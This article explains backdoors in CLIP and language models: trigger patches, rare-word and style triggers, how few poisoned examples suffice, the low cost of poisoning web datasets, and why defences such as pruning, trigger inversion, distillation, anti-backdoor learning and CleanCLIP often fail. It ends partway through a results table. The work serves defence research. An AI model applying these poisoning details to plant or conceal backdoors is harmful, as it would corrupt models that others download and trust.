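# Removing backdoors from pretrained vision-language and language models

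## What a backdoor in a pretrained model is and what removing it requires

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model behaves as users expect on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output that an attacker chose in advance, called the target. Attackers usually plant a backdoor with poisoned data, which are training examples that pair the trigger with the target. Removing a backdoor means changing the model so that the trigger has no effect, without harming its behavior on other inputs.

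The problem is most serious for pretrained models, which one organisation trains on a very large general dataset and many others then download and adapt. Most of the data comes from the public web, and nobody reads it all. An attacker can therefore post poisoned pages that someone may later train on, or post a poisoned model that others may download.

In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) took 1,500 pictures from a training set of 3 million captioned images. They pasted a 16-by-16-pixel patch of random noise onto each picture and replaced its caption with one like "a photo of a banana". The patch is the trigger and the class "banana" is the target. A model trained on this data will label almost any picture with the patch as a banana, even though the patch covers less than 1% of the picture.

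Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, did much the same to text, with the rare word "cf" as a trigger. They planted the backdoor in BERT, a language model that users adapt to their own tasks, and it remained after the user's own training on film reviews. One review in their tests calls a movie lifeless, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being positive. After the attack, with "cf" in the sentence, that rose to 100%. A rare trigger helps because a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor constantly and reveal it, and ordinary training would soon overwrite it.

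Other triggers are harder to see. Bansal and colleagues also tried faint noise over the whole image, a slight warp, and a "label-consistent" variant that adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention bananas, so no caption looks wrong. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested rare words, an innocuous sentence, a biblical writing style and a particular sentence structure as text triggers.

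### How CLIP ties a patch to a caption

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Its two networks are an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same dimension. Both vectors have norm one, so their inner product is their cosine similarity.

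Training works on batches of $N$ pairs. Write $I_j^e$ for the vector of image $j$ and $T_j^e$ for the vector of its caption. The contrastive loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j^e, T_j^e\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j^e, T_k^e\rangle/\tau)} + \sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k^e, T_k^e\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j^e, T_k^e\rangle/\tau)}\right)
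$$

The fraction in the first sum is the probability that the model assigns to an image's own caption, out of all $N$ captions in the batch. The second sum does the same for each caption, over the $N$ images. The loss falls as the vectors of matching pairs move together and those of mismatched pairs move apart. The temperature $\tau$, also learned in training, sets how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect the probabilities. At its starting value of 0.07, a caption whose cosine similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than another's gets about four times the probability.

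To classify pictures with a model trained on this objective, which doesn't involve classes, a user writes each class name into a caption of the form "a photo of a ...", encodes the captions, and gives each picture the class whose caption vector has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's vector. This is called zero-shot classification, and it requires no labelled images. Anyone who can pull a picture's vector towards the vector of the banana caption can therefore control the picture's label.

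The 1,500 poisoned pictures have only the patch in common, and their captions all name a banana, so training can lower the loss on every pair by teaching the image encoder to map the patch to "banana". Training could in principle also lower the loss by moving the caption vectors towards the pictures and leaving the image encoder unchanged. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out that this would defeat an attacker who wants to corrupt the image encoder. They therefore used many different captions for the target, because changing how the encoder treats the patch is then simpler than changing each caption's vector separately.

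The trigger changes the image vectors substantially. In Carlini and Terzis's poisoned model, two unrelated photographs typically have a cosine similarity near 0.1, and adding the patch to both raises it to 0.78. Bansal and colleagues used the faint-noise trigger and measured the distance $2 - 2\cos$ between photographs and their triggered copies. The average was 0.4 in a clean model and 1.62 in a poisoned one, which corresponds to cosines of 0.80 and 0.19. The trigger overrides most of what the encoder would otherwise record about the picture. Triggered pictures form their own cluster, at a distance of about 1.5 from real photographs of bananas, and the classifier matches that cluster to the banana caption.

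### Tokens, embeddings and layers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first component, the embedding table, holds a learned vector called a token embedding for each token in the vocabulary. BERT's table has 30,522 rows of 768 numbers. The row for a rare token such as "cf" changes little during ordinary training because the token seldom appears.

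The embeddings then pass through a stack of transformer layers, twelve in the standard BERT. In each layer, an attention step adds information from other positions to each vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The last layer outputs one vector per position, each of which now depends on the surrounding text. A classifier feeds one of these vectors, usually the one at a special marker in front of the text, to a classification head, which is a small final layer that produces one score per class.

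The last layer of a generative language model scores every entry in the vocabulary as the possible next token, whereas a classification head scores only a short list of classes. The target of a backdoor in a generative model can therefore be any text or behaviour. CLIP's text encoder is also a transformer, and it projects the vector at the end of the caption into the space it shares with the images.

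### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is

$$
\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target}}{\text{all triggered inputs from other classes}}
$$

Inputs that already belong to the target stay out of the count, because a banana labelled "banana" is no evidence of an attack.

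Bansal and colleagues poisoned a CLIP model with 1,500 patched pictures, then tested it on the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. They added the patch to the 49,950 photographs outside the banana class, and the model labelled about 49,920 of them as bananas, an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.94%. On all 50,000 photographs without the patch, it got about 9,530 right, a clean accuracy of 19.06%. This is low but normal for a CLIP model trained on only 3 million pairs, so it gave no sign of the backdoor. A public version trained on 400 million pairs scores 59.6%.

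A model's attack success rate (ASR) after backdoor removal is best judged against that of a comparable clean model, which is not always zero. When Kurita and colleagues inserted their trigger words into negative reviews, an unpoisoned classifier still called 4.2% of them positive. Ordinary mistakes land on the target class fairly often when there are two classes and almost never when there are a thousand.

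When a model produces free text, researchers have to decide what counts as the target behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. Their ASR is the share of triggered outputs that switch language, and their clean accuracy is the share of untriggered outputs that do not. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of outputs that stay in English after a string that resembles the trigger. A high near-trigger accuracy means the backdoor is precise, so a tester is unlikely to find it by accident with a similar string.

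### How little poison is enough

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning very little of the training data. Bansal and colleagues trained three CLIP models on 3 million pairs each, with different numbers of patched pictures. The attack success rate was 99.94% with 1,500 patched pictures, 98.1% with 300, and 95.26% with 75, or 0.0025% of the data.

The lowest figure should be treated with some caution. Carlini and Terzis also tried 75 poisoned examples in 3 million. They saw a weaker effect when the patch always sat in the same corner and almost none when its position varied, as it did in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different patches, captions and training lengths, any of which might explain the gap. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs evidently depends on details that a defender will not know. With 300 poisoned examples, Carlini and Terzis found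 the attack equally strong whether the training set held 50,000 pairs or 3 million, an early hint that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

Souly and colleagues showed this for language models on a much larger scale. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger followed by gibberish to each training set. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The result was similar for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000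 to 100,000 made little difference to the ASR for a given number of poisoned ones. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports a mean ASR of 38.8% across 12 models with only 10 poisoned fine-tuning examples, and no consistent relation to model size.

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more complex behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They found that with 2,500 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts after such training, and that the ASR rose with model size when the poisoned share of the data was fixed. The constant number of poisoned documents is therefore best read as a result about simple behaviours, but it still shows that a larger dataset can't be relied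 on to dilute the poison.

Cost is not much of an obstacle either. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the price of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M (40,000 of the public dataset's 400 million image-caption pairs) at about $60.

### What the defender holds

In every case, removal succeeds if the model responds to triggered inputs as a never-poisoned model would and maintains its performance on clean inputs. How much of this a defender can achieve, and how much they can check, depends on the resources available to them.

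Some defenders hold the poisoned training data. They can filter it before training, as *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) proposes for CLIP, or train in a way that stops the backdoor from forming. Jiang and colleagues, who take the second course, split the training loss into a clean task and a backdoor task:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_c}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_b}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]
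$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the clean data, $\mathcal{D}_b$ the poisoned data, $f_\theta$ the model and $\ell$ its error on one example. The defender wants a model that has learned the first term and not the second, but sees only the mixture. This is hard to achieve by filtering, because the few poisoned examples a filter misses can be enough to implant the backdoor. Bansal and colleagues adapted one detection method to CLIP, and it caught 64.66% of the 1,500 patched pictures. The remaining 530 or so were several times the number needed to implant the backdoor in their own tests. The ASR stayed at 99.89%, even though the method also trained the model to unlearn the examples it had caught. The method caught only three of the label-consistent examples.

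More often, the defender has downloaded a finished model and has only that model and some data they believe to be clean. Bansal and colleagues designed CleanCLIP for this situation. It fine-tunes the model on clean image-caption pairs, and it succeeds if the ASR is low for a trigger the defender has never seen. The defender can measure clean accuracy but not ASR, which requires the trigger. Researchers can report ASR only because they planted the trigger themselves. The defender also can't assume that any further training will remove the backdoor. Continued training on clean text slowly lowered the ASR in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), a short control run on clean text alone left the backdoors in place.

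A defender who knows the trigger is much better off, because they can train the model to ignore it and measure the ASR before and after. Bouger and colleagues do this training by inserting the trigger into ordinary text and teaching the model to produce the normal continuation. A low ASR shows only that the trigger no longer leads to the target. After a failed removal, the trigger may still push the output towards another class, a fault known as trigger shifting. A better test is whether the model gives the same answer with and without the trigger. Even this test covers only the known trigger, and the model may contain others.

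A defender who can only send inputs and read outputs, as when the model runs on another company's servers, cannot remove a backdoor because they cannot change the weights. They can only screen or alter the inputs. Jiang and colleagues describe detectors that look for words with an outsized effect on the model's output, and Bouger and colleagues mention paraphrasing, which may destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording. The defense succeeds if, across the whole service, triggered requests fail to produce the attacker's target output and ordinary requests still get good answers. The model still contains the backdoor, and anyone who reaches it without these input defenses can use the backdoor.

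## Why defences built for image classifiers do not carry over directly

Most early methods for removing backdoors come from work on image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a short list. CIFAR-10, a common test dataset, has 10 classes and 60,000 small images. A defender working on such a model can try every class in turn, retrain with little compute, and flip an image without making its label wrong. The defender loses some, but not all, of these advantages with CLIP and language models, so each defence has to be judged separately.

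Bansal and colleagues tested one classifier defence, anti-backdoor learning, directly in CLIP training, but for several others the closest evidence comes from image-only contrastive encoders. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compares these encoders with classifiers. The encoders learn without captions or labels, by giving similar vectors to two altered copies of one picture and dissimilar vectors to different pictures. The researchers planted the backdoor by adding a trigger to 1% of the training pictures, all from the target class. Their main trigger strengthens one band of frequencies across the whole picture, and another is a 5-by-5-pixel patch.

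### Pruning dormant neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reasoned in *Fine-Pruning* that a network which can learn a backdoor must have spare capacity. Neurons that stay near zero on ordinary inputs may serve only to recognise the trigger. The defender runs clean inputs through the model, records each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons starting with the least active. The first deletions change nothing, the next ones disable the backdoor, and later ones damage normal performance, at which point the defender stops. With accuracy loss limited to about 4%, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% on a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign detector.

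Pruning works only if the backdoor and clean behaviour use separate neurons. Liu and colleagues built an attack that puts both on the same neurons, and responded to it by pruning and then fine-tuning on clean data. Contrastive training may produce the same overlap without any effort from the attacker. When Li, Pang and colleagues pruned a backdoored classifier, removing about 240 neurons reduced the attack success rate to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive encoder, attack success and clean accuracy fell together, and they had to remove almost every neuron to stop the attack.

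They attribute this to the absence of labels. A classifier can learn that the trigger means "class 0" and ignore the rest of the picture. A contrastive encoder links the trigger to the target class only if it also registers what the poisoned pictures show, so it learns the two together. The attack failed once the trigger patch was large enough, which fits this explanation. With SimCLR, one of the three training methods they tried, the attack succeeded 57% of the time with a patch of size 5 and 0.1% of the time with a patch of size 10. In classifiers, success rose with trigger size and stayed near 100%.

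CLIP probably lies between supervised classifiers and image-only encoders. A poisoned caption acts much like a label, and the triggered pictures in Bansal and colleagues' model formed a cluster far from real bananas, whereas those in the image-only encoders mixed with the target class. The pruning failure therefore suggests that pruning may also fail on CLIP but does not establish it. Fine-pruning also has a mixed record on classifiers. In a comparison across six attacks in *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), it left an average ASR of 67%.

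A different pruning rule did work on a contrastive encoder. For each channel (the set of neurons that apply one filter across the picture), Li, Pang and colleagues used only the weights to compute an upper bound on how strongly its output can react to a change in its input. They then deleted the channels whose bound exceeded the layer's mean by more than $u$ standard deviations. This reduced the ASR from about 98% to 14.3% and clean accuracy from about 82% to 80.4%. The choice of $u$ has to be more exact than for a classifier, because $u$ worked between 2.2 and 3.0 in the contrastive encoder and between 1.8 and 6.5 in the classifier. They picked 2.4 from the bend in the clean-accuracy curve, which a defender can measure without knowing the trigger.

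### Searching for a trigger class by class

Trigger inversion means optimising a change to the input until it acts like the unknown trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a change to a picture $x$ by a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

$$
x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}
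$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ its colour channel. For each possible target class $y_t$, the defender solves

$$
\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|
$$

over a set of clean pictures. The first term is small when the model $f$ assigns the altered pictures to $y_t$, and the second keeps the mask small. In a clean model, turning every picture into a given class takes a large change. In a backdoored one, the target class needs only something about the size of the trigger. The defender therefore compares the masks and suspects any class whose mask is unusually small. The measure is an anomaly index, the mask's distance from the median size divided by the typical distance, with a threshold of 2. All six backdoored classifiers in the original tests scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2.

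The search needs a list of classes and takes longer as the list grows. On a face recogniser with 1,283 people, it took 14.6 seconds per person, or 5.2 hours. Stopping early on unpromising classes cut that to 1.3 hours, but a full scan of the larger models could take up to 17 days. CLIP has no fixed list, because any caption can serve as a class. Someone who uses it only to sort pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet classes could scan those, but would miss a backdoor aimed at a caption outside them, such as a person's name. Scanning is not feasible for a model that generates text, because a vocabulary the size of BERT's gives about 930 million possible two-token targets, which would take more than 400 years at 14.6 seconds each.

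Inversion is also harder for text because words can't be changed in small steps, as pixels can. In an image, the gradient shows which small changes bring the target closer. A defender can follow the gradient through the space of token embeddings, but the point it reaches will usually not be the embedding of any token. Jiang and colleagues mention one inversion method for text, PICCOLO, a detector that tries to recover the triggers embedded in a model. It has to deal with this mismatch somehow, which a search over pixels doesn't.

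The formula also uses one mask and one pattern for every picture, which suits a white square in the bottom right corner. The search can still find the patch in Bansal and colleagues' attack, which appears at a random position in each picture, because a model that responds to the patch anywhere will also respond to it in one fixed place. Triggers that depend on the picture are a more serious problem. A warp moves whatever pixels are already there, so no single pattern reproduces it. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, makes the same point about changes of image style, which inversion methods miss when they look for a static pattern. In text, a biblical writing style or a sentence structure poses the same problem.

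Li, Pang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on classifiers built on their contrastive encoders. The anomaly index of the target class was 0.72 for the frequency trigger and 1.09 for the patch, both well under the threshold. They attribute these low scores to the frequency trigger itself and to the heavy augmentation in contrastive training, which makes it hard to recover a stable pattern. On ordinary classifiers, the patch scored 4.57 but the frequency trigger scored only 1.47. Neural Cleanse would therefore have missed the frequency trigger under either kind of training, so only the patch result suggests that contrastive training is the obstacle.

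### Copying a fine-tuned teacher

Neural attention distillation is meant for a defender with a finished model and a little clean data. It starts by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect model on that data. The copy becomes the teacher, and the original, the student, then trains on the same data while imitating the teacher's inner layers. At a convolutional layer $l$, the activations $F^l$ form a stack of grids, one per channel. Summing their squares over the channels gives a single grid, the attention map $\mathcal{A}(F^l)$, which is large wherever the network responds strongly. The student $S$ minimises

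$$
\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(F_S(x),y) + \beta\sum_{l}\left\|\frac{\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)\|_2}-\frac{\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)\|_2}\right\|_2\right]
$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $T$ marks the teacher, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the imitation. With 5% of the clean training data, Li, Lyu and colleagues reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, while accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points.

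Parts of this method need adapting for other models. The loss requires a class label $y$, which an image-caption pair doesn't have, and text has no grid of positions on which to draw a two-dimensional map. These are engineering problems. The more fundamental problem is that the teacher has to be cleaner than the student. Fine-tuning alone cut the classifiers' average ASR to 37.36%, but in CLIP, further training on 100,000 clean pairs with the usual contrastive loss left the ASR of Bansal and colleagues' patch backdoor at 99.8%.

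Distillation can work even when the teacher is only partly cleaned. Against one attack that changes no labels, the fine-tuned classifier used as the teacher still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 75.08%, but distillation reduced the student's ASR to 9.18%. However, a teacher that still responds to the trigger almost every time gives the student very little useful behaviour to copy. Distillation in CLIP would therefore first need a better fine-tuning method, which might make distillation unnecessary.

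### Isolating poisoned examples during training

Anti-backdoor learning, or ABL, is for a defender who trains a model on data that may contain poison. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found that classifiers learn poisoned examples much faster than clean ones. In six of the nine attacks they plotted, the loss on poisoned pictures was almost zero after two passes through the data. ABL uses this in two stages:

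$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ABL}} =
\begin{cases}
\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell\right] & \text{early training}\\[4pt]
\mathbb{E}_{\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_c}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_b}[\ell] & \text{later training}
\end{cases}
$$

Early training lowers each example's loss $\ell$ to a threshold $\gamma = 0.5$ and raises it again if it falls below. Clean examples stay near the threshold, but poisoned ones are learned so easily that their loss drops below it. After 20 of the 100 passes, the defender puts the 1% of examples with the lowest loss into a suspect set $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_b$ and the rest into $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_c$. Later training continues as usual on $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_c$ but raises the loss on $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_b$ by gradient ascent.

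When 10% of the data is poisoned, the suspect set can hold at most a tenth of the poisoned images. This is enough because all the poisoned images share one target class, so breaking the link between the trigger and that class for some of them breaks it for the others. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate over ten attacks fell from 97.73% to 7.69%. Against a simple patch, the attack success rate was 4.98% even with half of the training set poisoned.

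The difference in learning speed between poisoned and clean examples largely disappeared in the image-only contrastive encoders. Li, Pang and colleagues found that the 1% of training data flagged as suspect contained 92.8% of the poisoned examples for a classifier, but 2.4% for a contrastive encoder. A random 1% of the data would have contained about 1% of them.

#### The test inside CLIP

Bansal and colleagues changed the way ABL finds its suspects. They reasoned that a clean CLIP model knows nothing of the link between patch and banana, so it should give a poisoned picture and its caption a low similarity. They scored every pair in the training set with the public CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs and flagged the 10,000 least similar. They then trained a new model with the loss

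$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(R) + \frac{\alpha}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} s_i^2
$$

where $P$ is the flagged set, $R$ the rest, $s_i$ the cosine similarity between picture $i$ and its caption, and $\alpha$ the weight of the added term. That term pushes the similarity of each flagged pair towards zero, as if picture and caption had nothing to do with each other. The four attacks were the patch (BadNet), the faint noise (Blended), the warp (WaNet) and the label-consistent patch, each with 1,500 poisoned pairs.

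| Attack | Poisoned pairs flagged | ASR without ABL | ASR with ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 64.66% (about 970) | 99.94% | 99.89% |
| Blended | 54.26% (about 814) | 99.45% | 99.41% |
| WaNet | – | 99.17% | 99.74% |
| Label-consistent | 0.2% (3) | 83.58% | 88.20% |

The defence had essentially no effect on the first three attacks, and the label-consistent attack became slightly stronger. A picture of a banana whose caption mentions a banana is a good match, so nothing about the pair would lead the clean model to flag it. Even for BadNet, more than 9,000 of the 10,000 flagged pairs were ordinary web pictures with poorly matching captions. The set-up also favours the defence by assuming access to a trustworthy model trained on 400 million pairs. A defender who already has such a model has little reason to train a weaker one on 3 million.

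A second experiment came closer to testing ABL's original way of finding poison, which the first had not tested. Bansal and colleagues found that during CLIP training, similarity rises much faster for poisoned pairs than for clean ones, as in a classifier but unlike in the image-only encoders. They therefore flagged the 5,000 pairs with the highest similarity at the eighth pass, in a training set of 1.5 million pairs, 1,000 of them poisoned. This caught 368 of the Blended examples and left the ASR at 98.53%. For WaNet, it caught 168 and left the ASR at 99.35%. The best time to look also varied with the number of poisoned examples, which a defender wouldn't know.

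Bansal and colleagues attribute the failure to the poisoned examples that the filter missed. That can't be the whole explanation, because ABL leaves at least 90% of the poisoned examples in a classifier's training set and still succeeds. The proportion of flagged examples that are poisoned looks at least as important. In the classifier, most flagged examples are poisoned, so raising their loss acts mainly on the trigger. In the Blended experiment, only 7% of the flagged pairs contained the trigger. The adapted loss is also gentler because it stops having an effect once a pair looks unrelated to the model, while ABL's gradient ascent has no such limit. Flagging fewer clean pairs or using a stronger loss might therefore work better, although giving the unlearning term more weight did not help.

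Li, Pang and colleagues found another way to isolate poison for the image-only encoders. Triggered pictures sit much closer together in the vector space than the pictures of any clean class, so a clustering algorithm can pick out the densest group. With 1% of the data poisoned, removing this group eliminated 96.6% of the poisoned pictures and 10.2% of the clean ones, and a model retrained on the rest had an ASR of 13.3%. A stricter definition of a cluster kept nearly all the clean pictures but left in about 100 poisoned ones, and the ASR was 43.8%. Pruning that model's sensitive channels lowered its ASR to 12.6%.

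Jiang and colleagues report that, in language models, ABL and a related method that limits the number of training passes often fail when the trigger is a writing style or a grammatical structure. They still assume that a model learns poisoned examples quickly, but they look for signs of this in the token embeddings instead of in the loss on whole examples.

### Augmenting the training images

Data augmentation randomly alters training images so that a model can't depend on incidental details. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) used two strong forms of it against backdoors. Mixup blends two images, and CutMix pastes part of one onto another. Both mix the labels in the same proportions as the images. This disrupts the trigger and weakens its link to a single class. CutMix greatly reduced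 the backdoor's effect and raised validation accuracy by 9%.

Defences that alter training pictures need a label that stays true of the altered picture, or at least one that can be averaged. A classifier can be trained on a blend labelled half cat and half dog, but there is no obvious average of "a cat asleep on a red sofa" and "two dogs on a beach". *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) points out that even mild changes can falsify a caption. Flipping a picture from left to right makes "the cup to the left of the plate" wrong, and altering the colours does the same to "a red car". Training CLIP on such pairs teaches it to ignore the details that a caption adds to a class name. Text has the same problem, because deleting a word such as "not" from a film review can reverse the correct label.

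CleanCLIP avoids the false captions by comparing an altered picture with its original instead of with the caption. The method still depends on which alterations are used, and Singh and colleagues found that regular patterns such as stripes can survive them.

### Fine-tuning the image encoder with labels

The strongest evidence that classifier defences can carry over comes from the simplest method. Bansal and colleagues took the image encoders from their poisoned CLIP models and trained them as ordinary classifiers on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures, 50 per class. After ten passes through the data, the attack success rate was 0% for the patch, noise and warp attacks, and 0.17% for the label-consistent attack. The attacker's target, banana, was still among the classes, so the model could still have given that answer. Clean accuracy rose from about 19% to 41%, though the first figure is for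 zero-shot classification and the second is for a model trained on the test classes.

A defence has to change the encoder itself. Training only a linear classifier on top of the unchanged poisoned encoder still left an attack success rate of 89.81%. Li, Pang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an encoder on CIFAR-100 and then fitted a classifier for CIFAR-10. It classified 53.3% of clean images and 18.1% of triggered ones correctly, and it put most of the triggered images in one wrong class. A user who downloads an encoder and adds a small classifier is therefore still exposed, even if their own data is clean.

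Fine-tuning CLIP on only 5,000 labelled pictures reduced the ASR to 0%, but clean accuracy was just 12.7%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the encoder may be forgetting what it learned in pretraining, including the backdoor. That would also explain the method's drawback. It produces a classifier for 1,000 fixed classes, and nothing in its training keeps the image vectors aligned with those of the text encoder. The model needs that alignment to search pictures by description or classify them by a new caption.

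This tradeoff is worthwhile for someone who has the labels and needs only a classifier, at least against these four attacks. But supervised fine-tuning does not always remove a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues' trigger words survived a user's own training on labelled film reviews. Such training barely changes the embedding of a rare word, whereas every image passes through the same filters that detect a patch, so fine-tuning can change those filters.

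The table lists the assumptions behind these defences, and what a defender of CLIP or a language model can use in their place.

| Assumption | Why it fails | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger has its own neurons, dormant on clean inputs | In image-only contrastive encoders, trigger and ordinary features share neurons; CLIP may be similar | Pruning by each channel's sensitivity, computed from the weights |
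| There is a short, fixed list of classes to scan | Any caption or generated text can be the target | A search for changes that make unrelated pictures' vectors alike, whatever the target |
| The input is continuous | Text consists of separate tokens (CLIP's images remain continuous) | Inspection of the token embeddings |
| The trigger is one pattern in a fixed place | Warps, image styles and sentence structures depend on the input | Retraining that does not require reconstructing the trigger |
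| Clean fine-tuning gives a cleaner teacher | CLIP's usual loss left the patch backdoor at 99.8% | A fine-tuning loss that itself weakens the trigger |
| Poison stands out early and shares one label | Flagged sets in CLIP were mostly clean, and label-consistent poison looked normal | Density filtering, so far shown on image-only encoders; changes in token embeddings for text |
| The label survives augmentation | Flipping or recolouring a picture can falsify its caption | Comparing a picture with its own altered copy |
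| The output is a single label | Supervised fine-tuning gives up CLIP's open vocabulary | Fine-tuning on image-caption pairs |

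## Fine-tuning CLIP on clean image-caption pairs

A defender who wants to keep CLIP's open vocabulary can fine-tune it on image-caption pairs, which keeps the image and text encoders aligned. The simplest way is to continue the original training on trusted pairs. Bansal and colleagues tried this on their four poisoned models, using the usual contrastive loss and ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 99.8% for the patch and at 98% or more for the faint noise and the warp. It fell noticeably only for the label-consistent attack, from 83.58% to 70.12%.

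The backdoor survives because none of the clean pictures contains the trigger. The loss depends only on the pictures and captions in the batch, so a model that maps the patch to "banana" gets the same loss as an otherwise identical model that ignores the patch. The weights that respond to the patch change only as a side effect of other updates. Those updates were probably small, because the clean pairs came from the same collection as the pretraining data and the model already fitted them. In slides on the same work, Bansal and colleagues report that the average distance between a photograph and its triggered copy fell only from 1.62 to 1.58.

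Missing counterexamples can't be the whole explanation, though, because the labelled ImageNet pictures that cleaned the image encoder in the previous section contained no trigger either. That training used a different loss and a learning rate ten times higher, so it probably changed the encoder far more. Its success suggests that training on clean data can remove a backdoor as a side effect, even when the trigger is unknown, provided it disturbs the right weights. CleanCLIP disturbs the weights by training on distorted copies of the data. A later method, PAR, pushes the model directly away from its poisoned state.

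### CleanCLIP

For every clean picture $I_j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, CleanCLIP makes an altered copy $\tilde{I}_j$, and for every caption $T_j$ an altered caption $\tilde{T}_j$. The encoders turn all of them into vectors, for which the formula uses the same letters. An added loss then compares pictures only with pictures and captions only with captions:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(m(I,\tilde{I})+m(T,\tilde{T})\big),\qquad m(a,\tilde{a}) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\log\frac{e^{\langle a_j,\tilde{a}_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\langle a_j,\tilde{a}_k\rangle/\tau}}
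$$

Here $a$ stands for either the pictures or the captions. The term $m$ is small when each vector lies closer to that of its own altered copy than to those of the other altered copies in the batch. This kind of training is called self-supervised because it needs no labels and, for the pictures, no captions. The full loss adds it to the contrastive one with a weight $\lambda$:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}
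$$

The method alters the images with AutoAugment, a published collection of strong distortions such as rotation, shearing and colour changes. It alters the captions with EDA, which replaces, inserts, swaps or deletes words, so "A dog wearing sunglasses" might become "A dog wearing shades". In the standard set-up, $\lambda$ is 1 and the model makes ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs, or 3.3% of the pretraining data, in batches of 64. The learning rate starts at $10^{-5}$ and falls along a cosine curve. Singh and colleagues say each step takes one and a half times as much computation as a step of ordinary CLIP training, because the altered copies need an extra forward pass.

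Bansal and colleagues argue that training each encoder on its own kind of data weakens the link between trigger and caption. The altered images don't contain the trigger, so this loss doesn't directly train the encoder to ignore it. But it penalises the encoder if its output changes when a distortion destroys fine detail, and triggers such as faint noise or a small patch of random pixels consist of similar detail.

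They fine-tuned the poisoned models with each loss separately and then with the sum. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Attack | No fine-tuning | Contrastive only | Self-supervised only | Sum (CleanCLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 19.06% / 99.94% | 18.49% / 99.8% | 13.05% / 0.9% | 18.10% / 10.46% |
| Faint noise | 18.33% / 99.45% | 17.83% / 99.0% | 11.09% / 0.5% | 18.14% / 9.8% |
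| Warp | 18.83% / 99.17% | 17.87% / 98.0% | 12.79% / 0.02% | 18.69% / 0.1% |
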